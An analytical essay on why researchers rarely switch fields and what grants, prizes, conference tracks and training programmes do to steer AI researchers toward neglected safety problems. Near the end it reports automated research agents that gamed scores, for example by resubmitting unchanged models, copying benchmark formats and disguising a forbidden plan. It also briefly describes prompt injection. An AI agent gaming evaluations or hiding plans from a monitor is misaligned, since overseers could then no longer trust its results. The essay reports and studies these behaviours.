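NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, when he was director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one purpose of the calls was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Members of Congress also have some influence, because they ask for research on particular diseases. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call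 about dangerous microbes.

To measure how far a call was from a scientist's earlier work, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's publications. He used a method that Lin and Wilbur (2007) had developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The similarity of two documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼₐ wⱼᵦ, with wⱼₓ = λⱼₓ √(1/fⱼ),

where λⱼₓ is larger the more often document x mentions topic j, and fⱼ is how common the topic is in all documents. Each shared topic appears in both weights, so its contribution is divided by fⱼ. If two topics come up equally often in both documents but one is a hundred times rarer in the literature, the rarer topic adds a hundred times as much to the score. A shared interest in an obscure virus therefore counts for far more than a shared mention of cells.

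Myers then paired about 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs, or about 11,000 in all. In most of the other pairs, the call was so far from the scientist's subject that they had no reason to consider it.

### The effect of similarity and money on who applied

Scientists mostly answered calls already close to their work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile were hardly any more likely to apply, even though their work was closer to the call than that of four fifths of their colleagues.

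Larger sums also attracted more applicants, though the effect was smaller. This effect is harder to measure because a larger sum also attracts rivals, and a scientist who expects many rivals may not apply. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals each scientist should have expected. He predicted every scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and its similarity to their work, and added up the chances of all the other scientists. He then re-estimated the effects of money and similarity with the expected number of rivals held fixed.

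The table gives results from one version of the model, which compares each call with the most similar paper the scientist had published in the previous five years. A standard deviation measures how much scientists or calls typically differ from the average.

| Change | Extra applications per 10,000 pairs, ignoring rivals | Extra applications per 10,000 pairs, with expected rivals held fixed |
|---|---|---|
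| Similarity higher by one standard deviation | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Money higher by one standard deviation | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Accounting for rivals nearly doubles the estimated effect of money, but the effect of similarity is still more than four times as large. In this version of the model, if a scientist's research were one standard deviation less similar to a call, the money would have to increase by about 4.3 standard deviations (17.5 / 4.1) for the scientist to be as likely to apply as before.

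The NIH did not set the sums at random. If it offered more money for topics that scientists found dull or difficult, money would seem to have less effect than it does. This is plausible, because the staff described using the money to fill gaps. But Congress may have favored topics that scientists already found attractive, which would make money seem to have more effect, since groups that lobby for research on a disease tend to be more active where the science is promising.

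### The price of a small change of direction

Myers concluded from such comparisons that a scientist's expected funding must increase fourfold to move her one standard deviation away from her earlier work. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. In one of his samples, applicants asked for $1.9 million on average and had a 47 per cent chance of success, so their expected funding was about $0.9 million. Guaranteeing them the whole amount would only have about doubled their expected funding.

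One standard deviation is a small change in topic. Myers gave the example of a scientist whose last project was a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project for her would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer to her last one would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers said that virologists who develop vaccines tend to keep doing so.

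People still quote a cost from the abstract of a 2018 draft, which equated the fourfold increase with an extra $1 million a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted that abstract. The published version gives no dollar amount in its abstract, only the statement that a small change of direction requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". In a blog post before publication, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change her work by 30 per cent, more than any common type of NIH grant pays.

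Specialists are useful because they have spent years on one subject, and virology would be worse if virologists were willing to become economists for a modest sum. The high price of getting scientists to change fields therefore doesn't show that they are stubborn, nor does it mean that funders should stop trying. Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change direction. For the grants he knew of in 2019, funders expected results from the start, so applicants had to be ready to do the new work before they had the money to learn how.

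### What the winners did afterwards

Scientists who win a grant differ from those who lose, so comparing their later work would not show the grant's effect. Myers avoided much of this problem by using the way the NIH divides its budget. Panels of scientists in the same specialty judge the quality of proposals, but the money comes from separate institutes for cancer, heart disease and so on. Two equally good proposals can go to institutes with different amounts to spend that year, so one may be funded and the other rejected.

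Winners of the targeted grants published more than comparable unsuccessful applicants and wrote papers closer to the topic of the call. Myers reported that both differences faded after four to five years, and he inferred that a lasting change of direction might cost much more. But some winners may have solved the problem they were paid to work on, which would make moving on sensible.

In the published study, Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and concluded that the targeted ones might more than make up for their higher cost, because more productive scientists seemed to pursue them. However, the appendix reports no reliable difference between targeted and ordinary grants in their effect on the average standing of the journals where the papers appeared. If the benefit comes from who applies, it is also partly a selection effect, since a call that attracts unusually productive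 people takes their time away from other work.

### Why moving is expensive

Myers lists several reasons for the high switching costs. A piece of laboratory equipment in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000. Years of specialised training also affect which ideas a scientist notices and how well she can judge them. She may prefer her present subject, and her colleagues' choices influence her too.

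The people already in a field can also keep others out. Myers cites *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2019), which used the untimely deaths of scientists to study who entered their fields afterwards. Researchers from neighbouring fields moved in, without needing a grant to interest them in the problem. They may have been waiting for less competition, or for someone who could block their papers to leave.

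Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much scientists value choosing their own work. He surveyed postdoctoral biologists about their job offers. Some employers let researchers pursue and publish their own research. Among offers made to the same person, the jobs with this freedom paid less.

He had to compare offers to the same person because the best candidates tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. For example, a strong candidate might have two offers of $100,000 from employers that allow this freedom and one of $110,000 from an employer that doesn't, while a weaker candidate has one offer of $70,000 with freedom and two of $80,000 without. The offers with freedom and the offers without it both average $90,000, so freedom seems to cost nothing, even though each candidate would have to give up $10,000 to get it.

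Stern's finding held when he left out university jobs. Real salary offers are better evidence than a survey of opinions, but they also reflect what employers thought they could pay, not only what candidates wanted. The freedom to publish also helps a scientist get her next job, so some of the people who accepted lower salaries may have done so to advance their careers. A biologist could have accepted less both for that reason and because she enjoyed choosing her own problems. An NIH call on a set topic takes away some of this freedom, which is another reason to expect it to be expensive.

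### The pivot penalty

Researchers may also stay in their field because they expect their work to do worse elsewhere, and on average it does. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million US patents granted between 1985 and 2015. They found that the further people moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had.

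They measured the distance of a move by the journals that a researcher cites. If bₖ is the number of times her earlier papers cite journal k, and aₖ is the number of times her new paper does, the distance is

1 − Σₖ aₖbₖ / (√Σₖaₖ² √Σₖbₖ²).

The distance is 0 if a researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before and 1 if she cites none of them. For example, her earlier papers might cite one journal 30 times and another 40 times, while her new paper cites the second journal 8 times and a third, new to her, 6 times. The numerator is then 40 × 8 = 320, and the square roots in the denominator are √(30² + 40²) = 50 and √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the distance is 1 − 320/(50 × 10) = 0.36. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

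Researchers who moved further from their earlier work had more trouble getting their papers published, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. Their papers received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most cited 5 per cent. Patents followed a similar pattern. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields and career stages, among more and less productive researchers, and with different kinds of funding and collaboration. The penalty has grown over time, perhaps because newcomers to a field now have more to learn before they can contribute.

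One objection is that researchers who are doing badly may be more likely to change field. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a partial check because it gave successful researchers in many fields a reason to change topic at the same time. Papers on COVID-19 had unusually high impact because so many people wanted the information, but their impact was much lower when the researchers' earlier work was further from the topic.

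A researcher deciding whether to move has to consider both effects together. If, to use made-up numbers, a typical paper in her old field gets 10 citations, a COVID-19 paper by a specialist gets 20, and moving from a distant field cuts that by 40 per cent, she can expect 12. That is fewer than the specialists get but more than if she had stayed. A penalty for distance therefore doesn't always make moving bad for a career. On a topic as urgent as COVID-19, a paper with few citations could still have helped a hospital.

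In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of the study's working version praised the data but thought that the researchers had not looked hard enough for benefits of changing direction. The reviewer suggested that rewards for such work may come later, so a count of early citations would undervalue it. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and pointed out that journals' preferences change.

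The measure is also limited because it compares each new paper with all of the author's earlier work. A researcher's first paper in a new field counts as a large change, but her fifth counts as a much smaller one because her record now includes the other four. If she struggles at first and later does excellent work, her struggles count as the result of a large change and her excellent work as the result of a small one. Following researchers for ten years after they change fields would show more fairly whether they gained from it.

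But late citations can't easily explain why the papers were harder to publish. Reviewers may have been wary of an unfamiliar name, or the papers may have been worse. The journal Nature took the penalty as a reason to help people who change fields. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that Nature's editorial called for such moves to be encouraged and celebrated. Whether that would help depends on the cause of the penalty, since celebrating a researcher's move doesn't teach them the new field.

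### How professors would respond to different grants

If changing direction is hard, funders might hope to make it easier with longer or larger grants. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this by asking professors at the 150 US institutions with the largest research budgets to imagine suddenly receiving a grant they could spend on any research project. Myers and Tham chose the grant's size and length at random and asked each professor how the money would change their work. The possible answers included taking on riskier projects, working faster, expanding existing projects, making results more reliable and moving to less related topics.

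Professors who imagined larger grants were more likely to say they would expand their existing work, while those who imagined smaller grants were more likely to choose less related topics. Funders who hope that a large grant will give people room to explore may therefore be disappointed. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had the job security of tenure. Longer and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed, which suggests that they hurry partly because they compete for money.

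All these effects were small. Changing the size or length of a grant by 15 to 30 per cent moved the share of professors choosing a given answer by one or two percentage points.

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. They assumed that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years was proportional to

A^0.8 × D^0.2,

where 0.8 is roughly the figure that fitted the answers best. A 1 per cent increase in money is then worth about four times as much as a 1 per cent increase in time. A professor with $300,000 for three years would accept a fourth year if the total fell to no less than 300,000 × (3/4)^0.25, or about $279,000. She would give up only $21,000 for the extra year. The average in the survey was about $50,000, because many of the imaginary grants were larger.

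These are stated preferences about hypothetical grants, but because nobody had to apply, they separate a grant's effect on a given professor's plans from the kind of professor who would seek it, which is harder to do with records of real grants. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

Real grants have sometimes been associated with larger changes in research direction. In a study that Myers and Tham discuss, Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with others funded by the NIH. The institute's grants were larger, longer and less restrictive. Its scientists changed direction more often and produced more highly cited papers, but also more papers that were hardly cited. The combination of these grant features may encourage exploration, though the institute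 may also have been good at finding people who would have explored anyway.

### Topics that grew after a prize

Prizes cost much less than paying thousands of scientists to change fields. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined nearly all recognised scientific prizes and more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They compared each topic associated with a prize to similar topics without one.

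| Five to ten years after the prize | Difference from matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Scientists who stayed with the topic | 55% more |
| Newcomers | 37% more |
| Star scientists who joined | 47% more |

Stars here are the most highly cited 5 per cent of scientists in a discipline. Topics grew more when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent research or came with money.

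More funding does not seem to explain the difference. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study* reports that almost 3,000 prizewinning topics with NIH funding received no more of it than matched topics, before or after the prize. Brian Uzzi told the magazine that prizes drive science and that he had found no evidence for the common belief that money does. His claim about money goes too far, because the comparison shows only that money did not cause this particular difference. It doesn't test what would happen if a funder gave a topic more, and in Myers's study money did attract applicants, if weakly.

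Uzzi thinks that a prize makes scientists aware of a topic and persuades them that it is about to grow. According to an article from the American Physical Society, the boost is much larger than the growth that a typical increase in NIH or National Science Foundation funding would bring. Prizes may not cause all of this growth, because committee members know their field well and may pick topics that are about to grow for other reasons. Comparing prizewinning topics with others that had similar histories would not rule this out. Some newcomers may also have left the comparison topics for the prizewinning ones, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the overall increase in research.

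Prizes of this kind also go to work that has already succeeded, so they may discourage people from looking for a better approach, as seeing a ruby did in the gem game. To help a neglected problem, the committee would need to find good work in a field few people follow and reward it early.

### Cheaper entry and faster changes of topic in AI

We can learn little about AI from the dollar figures in biomedicine. An AI researcher can try a new topic without buying the laboratory equipment a virologist needs, as the cheap runs of the NanoGPT speedrun show. But research on the largest models requires a great deal of computing power or a job at one of the few companies that have it. Someone who leaves such a job for a neglected problem may give up far more in salary than any of the NIH's applicants did.

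Similarity to earlier work probably does matter in AI too, because its importance depends on what people know as well as on what they own. Wikipedia editors who received SuggestBot's recommendations also responded much more to tasks that resembled their earlier work. In AI safety, this would favour interpretability and other subjects close to ordinary machine learning over agent foundations, which requires mathematics that an engineer may never have studied.

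Many moves into safety would be very small by Hill and colleagues' measure. Our programmer could go from the speedrun to interpretability and still cite papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so the measured distance would be small even if her purpose had changed completely. The penalty should therefore be modest for someone who uses familiar methods on a safety question and larger for someone who leaves engineering for theory or policy.

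AI topics also change quickly, as the rapid growth of RLHF and interpretability shows. When knowledge goes out of date this fast, a researcher gives up less by leaving her old subject, and a grant can be useful even if its effect is temporary. Myers's winners drifted back after four to five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

But fast growth in a topic doesn't prove that individual researchers change direction easily. The main conferences have grown so much since 2019 that newcomers could have written most of the papers on the new topics. Funders may need to spend much less to influence students than established researchers, since students have little earlier work to move away from. Myers's estimates come from people who already had publications to compare with a funding call, so they provide almost no evidence about students.

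The grant-design survey has a similar gap, because it covers professors, while company engineers, students and hobbyists do much of AI research. Its finding that long grants made professors more adventurous only if they had tenure may still be relevant. A young researcher on a short contract may need the prospect of a job afterwards before she takes on a question with no score.

Stern's result seems likely to hold for some AI researchers. A university or institute can offer freedom to publish in place of a company's salary, and this should become more attractive as the leading companies publish less. But the effect could harm safety as easily as help it, because someone who accepts lower pay to choose her own problems may choose to work on making training faster.

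The effect of prizes is harder to judge. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Gaule, 2026) uses a ranking of the 99 most prestigious scientific prizes, in which computer science had few for its size, while physics, the life sciences and mathematics had many. Half of the 99 were first given after 1980 and a third after 2000, so a new prize can become prestigious within a working lifetime. A prize for AI research might have a large effect because computer science has few other prestigious prizes, or a small one because researchers already learn from benchmarks and social media which topics are growing.

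## Attempts to draw AI researchers to neglected problems

People who run AI contests, conferences and funds have tried prizes, publication credit, training and grants. They usually report how many people took part and how much money they gave out, but rarely know what the participants would have worked on otherwise.

### A contest on a problem without a score

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, began offering prizes for ideas on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose a model guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show, and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The model may contain the information that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The problem is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, to answer truthfully using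 the information in the model.

A reporter that only imitates what a human viewer would believe gives the same answers as a truthful one whenever people can check them. Training on checked answers therefore rewards both equally, and no test score can distinguish them. Our programmer's question about supervision has no score for much the same reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any training method that survived every counterexample the center's staff had published so far. A method that was also new to the judges and promising enough could win $50,000. The staff judged the entries because no computer could.

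One group of entrants, including Sam Marks, imagined a thief who puts up the screen a little faster on each attempt, until the camera no longer catches him doing it. Events hardly change between the last attempt the camera catches and the next one, so a truthful reporter would hardly change its answers. A reporter that imitates a human viewer would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". The entrants suggested penalising sudden switches. The judges' counterexample was a model that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the text of a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so a truthful reporter for that model would also switch suddenly.

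The staff also offered to read rough outlines and say whether they might qualify, and they invited questions, even "dumb" ones. Entrants therefore got fairly quick feedback on a problem where there is normally none. Giving this feedback took a lot of staff time, and the judges admitted that their standards had shifted between the first and second halves of the contest.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest brought in 197 proposals. The center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counted only 30 proposals, from 25 people, by the middle of January, so most arrived after that.

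The average award was about $1,390 per proposal, including those that won nothing. One entrant, who wasn't eligible for a prize, spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem and said a good part of it felt like leisure. If those hours were typical, entrants could expect an average of roughly $55 an hour, though about seven in ten proposals earned nothing.

The judges were pleased with the quality of the entries but surprised by how similar they were. About 90 per cent fell into a few families, and most explored approaches the center had already considered, so the contest produced few ideas that were new to the center. But the center had said beforehand that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it deliberately paid for good ideas it had already had.

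Many of the entrants it named were already established in the field, including Mary Phuong and Victoria Krakovna, safety researchers at DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy. Others were less established. Marks and another entrant, Nicholas Schiefer, later co-wrote a 2024 safety paper on models that tamper with their own rewards. Both stayed in safety research, though not on ELK itself, and anyone willing to spend a week on an abstract alignment problem may have been heading into the field already.

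An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, did worse at keeping people's interest. Its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. Its organisers thought it lacked prestige and took too much of their time. It asked for good alignment work of any kind, so entrants had to find a problem before they could start. One forum participant observed that nearly all its winners already had the time or funding to think about alignment, and suggested smaller payments for good attempts. A winner replied that he had developed his idea in five to ten hours a week while doing research on molecule design. But he had done it for fun and for a job application, so the prize may have rewarded work he would have done anyway.

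### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Later in 2022, researchers at New York University and elsewhere ran a contest with partly automatic scoring. Entrants had to find an important task on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers hoped to learn where ordinary training teaches models to behave in ways nobody wants. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* listed a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes.

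Entrants wrote at least 300 questions with answers and tested them on several sizes of the model GPT-3. Most winning tasks were scored by a loss like the speedrun's, the average of −ln p. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the right option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1. If a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a large one gives it 0.2, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.61, which means the larger model did worse. An entrant could try an idea, see how the loss changed with model size and revise the questions, much as a speedrun entrant can test and revise an idea.

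In one winning task, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder". In another, the model had to give the first digit of π after the prompt redefined π as 462.

The organisers knew that entrants could exploit the score. For example, larger models would almost certainly do worse on a set of true-or-false questions with the answers swapped. The organisers therefore hired people to check the answers, and ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not test beforehand.

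McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that they received 99 submissions over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 and no second or grand prizes, spending $55,000 of the $250,000 available. The score made it easy to find the trend they had asked for, and many entries showed it. Only the judges could decide whether the failure was important, and few entries made a strong case that it would matter in real use.

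Some of the patterns did not last. When McKenzie and colleagues included results from the newer models PaLM and GPT-4, they found that performance on several winning tasks fell as models grew, then rose again. An entrant who hoped to work on such a failure for years might have seen it disappear within months. Prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is supposed to process, lasted longer. It was a winning task in 2022, and people still study it.

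The winners also became co-authors of the published paper, which may have been worth more to a student than a share of $5,000. One winner, who entered as "The Floating Droid", stayed anonymous and gave up that benefit. Neither this paper nor the ELK results report what entrants did next.

### ARC Prize and its automatic score

ARC Prize is a contest to write programs that solve coloured-grid puzzles by working out a rule from a few examples. People find the puzzles fairly easy. The contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, where a computer marks each entry. It is not a safety contest and has no connection with the Alignment Research Center.

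ARC Prize (2024) reported 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries in its first year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reported 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries between late March and early November 2025. The grand prize that year was $700,000 for a program that solved at least 85 per cent of a private set of puzzles within a cost limit, and the first-place team solved 24 per cent.

| Contest | Entries | Who or what marked them | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid |
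|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | 197 proposals | Researchers | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 submissions | A score, then researchers | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| ARC Prize 2025, scores | 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams | A score | $700,000 | $25,000 |
| ARC Prize 2025, papers | 90 papers | Researchers | $50,000 | $50,000 |

ARC Prize teams entered about ten times each on average, so it is fairer to compare the 1,455 teams with the 197 proposals, which is still a ratio of about seven to one. But ARC Prize also lasted far longer, advertised a much larger sum, used a website that contestants already visit, and didn't require them to read a long theoretical report before starting. The automatic score is only one of several possible reasons for its popularity.

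The paper competition allows a closer comparison because it had the same organisers and puzzles as the score competition. In 2025, ARC Prize paid $50,000 for the best paper and $25,000 for the best score, but the score competition had 16 times as many teams as there were papers. Writing a paper takes longer than uploading a program, and many people were probably drawn to the $700,000 instead. Still, doubling the reward did not make up for the extra work and the wait for a judge. Interest in the papers is growing, as ARC Prize received more in 2025 than the 47 submitted in 2024, while the number of teams has hardly changed.

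Some evidence suggests that the contest changed what people work on. In 2024, ARC Prize said it knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to its puzzles, and had heard of similar efforts inside large companies. The organisers have an interest in saying so, but a start-up that moves its staff gives up more than a hobbyist who enters on a weekend. Two of the three highest-scoring teams in 2025, the ARChitects and MindsAI, also ranked near the top in 2024.

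### A conference track for datasets

NeurIPS created its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, partly because data work earned researchers little credit. The founders, Joaquin Vanschoren and Serena Yeung, argued that good models depend on good data and that researchers too often tested their methods on whatever datasets were convenient. A dataset paper accepted to the track would count as a NeurIPS paper, which a hiring committee would recognise.

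The dataset track received 484 submissions in 2021 and 1,995 in 2025. Submissions to the main conference grew more slowly, from about 9,100 to about 21,600, so the track's share of all submissions rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 8 per cent.

The timing makes it hard to credit the track with all of this. If researchers had been waiting for recognition, submissions should have climbed soon after it opened, but they fell to 447 in 2022. They more than doubled to 987 in 2023, in the first submission round after ChatGPT's release, when companies and laboratories suddenly needed new ways to test language models. News of the track may also have spread slowly, or authors may have waited to see whether employers respected it. Some of the papers would have gone to the main conference or other venues if the track hadn't existed.

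The track probably helped safety research, whatever its effect on the total, because researchers can publish a test for deception or dangerous knowledge there without also inventing a new method. But it favours problems for which somebody can build a dataset, and offers nothing to someone with a good argument that a dataset would fail to capture the problem.

### Training people in safety research

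MATS takes people with technical ability, gives them a stipend and a place to work, and pairs them with an experienced safety researcher for about three months. Many continue for longer.

MATS has reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety, but this doesn't show how many of them would have done so without the programme. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows are in safety two years later. MATS moved ten people into the field if 70 of them would have been there anyway, and 50 if only 30 would have been. An alumni survey would give the same 80 per cent in both cases. Applicants have usually read about AI risk and decided to give up a summer for it, so the true number could easily be closer to ten.

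Asking alumni what they would have done without the programme helps a little to estimate its effect. They know which other offers they had, but those who enjoyed the programme and got jobs through it may overestimate what it did for them. Some might have reached the same job eventually, in which case the benefit is the year they saved. If safety jobs are limited, a fellow who takes one may also displace another applicant who was nearly as good.

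A common objection, also made in the dispute over interpretability, is that such programmes train people for capabilities teams. MATS can reply that very few of its alumni have said they work on capabilities, and that many of its fellows could have got such a job without its help. But former fellows who have left safety may be less likely to fill in the survey. The reply also depends on what counts as capabilities work, since a fellow who joins a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI helps the company make its models safer and perhaps also easier to sell.

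The programmes also influence which safety problems people choose. A fellow normally works on something that a mentor already studies, and mentors can take on more fellows for projects that produce a result within three months. A programme could therefore bring many people into safety research and still leave the problems that take longest to study as neglected as before.

### Grants and salaries

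The Alignment Project is a grant programme run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government. It has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The money pays for researchers' time and computing power, and the organisers believe a shortage of both has held the field back.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round. It shortlisted 101 proposals and has announced 60 grantees, so at most about one application in 13 has succeeded. If most of the applications were serious, many people are willing to work on alignment when paid to, and lack of money explains some of the neglect.

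But researchers can apply for funding without changing subject. A professor who studies game theory or software verification can describe an existing project in terms of alignment. Myers's study of biomedical grants suggests that small, easy moves like this are to be expected, and they may be just what the funders want, because such people bring methods that safety researchers lack. To count how many applicants changed direction, somebody would have to compare their proposals with their earlier papers, as Myers did.

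Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded the field for much longer. In early 2025 it asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. A funder that lists areas this way shows people which problems it thinks are neglected, but it also makes work on other problems harder to fund.

Pay within the large companies does not seem to push people away from safety. In 2025, Anthropic advertised posts for alignment researchers at more than $300,000 a year, roughly the same as its capabilities posts. Pay differed much more between employers. The AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British government but well below what a company would pay the same person. A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety inside a company may lose no income, while one who leaves to work on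 a theoretical question at a charity or university may lose more than half of hers. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to choose the safety problems that companies want to solve.

The Alignment Project could give much better evidence of its effect than MATS's alumni survey or the growth of the NeurIPS track. About 40 shortlisted proposals did not receive one of the first 60 grants. If the institute follows both groups for five years and the grantees do much more alignment research, the grants probably made a difference, though the grantees may also have had better proposals. The institute could reduce that problem by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rated about equally. MATS could make a similar comparison between the last few applicants it accepted and the first few it rejected, who should have been much alike when they applied.

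### Automated researchers

Companies have begun to give some safety problems to AI agents instead of attracting people to them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this could reduce neglect by freeing researchers from well-specified problems to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

They tested agents on a stand-in for supervising AI that is more able than its supervisors. A weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and the agents look for ways to help the stronger model overcome its teacher's mistakes. If W is the weak teacher's score, S is the student's, and C is the score the student would get from correct labels, the measure of success is

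(S − W) / (C − W).

The score is the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closes, so a student at 75 scores 0.75 when the teacher is at 60 and the ceiling is 80. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Our programmer might have built a stand-in like this one, and the agents would now beat her at it. Her harder question was whether the result carries over, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model at Anthropic, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly.

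In August 2026, Anthropic released a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which set agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote a training program, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

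The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closed, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 scored 50 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n scores) across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its ordinary average would be 60 per cent but its geometric mean zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by solving one test and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

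The agents reduced all ten faults and, by Anthropic's account, closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly remained effective in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processor, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

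The study acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't correct mistakes, and on three of the seven faults none of their ideas helped without harming the model's abilities. The agents made about 150 scored attempts per fault and reported the best. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random noise would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the improvements were more than noise, but the margin over the human researchers is probably too large. The comparison does show how useful quick feedback is, and some of the agents' apparent skill came from being able to try again, which the human researchers couldn't do.

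### Which problems the agents can take over

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, and contrast them with scalable oversight and ELK. ELK had no benchmark score to improve, so its contest needed human judges and the agents could not have run this kind of search on it. Because the study left out unscored problems, it can't show that agents relieve their neglect.

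The agents' results suggest that a neglected problem may need fewer people once it has good tests. The conference count found only 34 papers on scheming and deception in more than seven years, yet benchmarks built by a few people were enough for the agents to close 85 per cent of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs. The deception was fairly simple, though. The tests detected when a model under pressure stated something it "knew" to be false, and researchers could check the facts, which they can't do in the cases that ELK concerns.

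The agents also tended to choose similar methods, as people do. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a technique close to one already in the literature. On power-seeking, 95 per cent used the same general kind of training. This did no obvious harm, since the variety of the agents' ideas had little to do with their scores. When Chen and colleagues made two agents propose only unusual methods, the results were as good or better on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the unusual method was much better for power-seeking and worse for sycophancy. Starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference. In the earlier study, however, Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different direction helped a great deal.

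Some agents pursued the score instead of the goal, and a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that future agents may hide it better.

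Researchers at the AI Security Institute think honest error is the larger danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is reliably poor. It argues that alignment has more of these tasks than capabilities research, where a team can train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge what safer tests imply.

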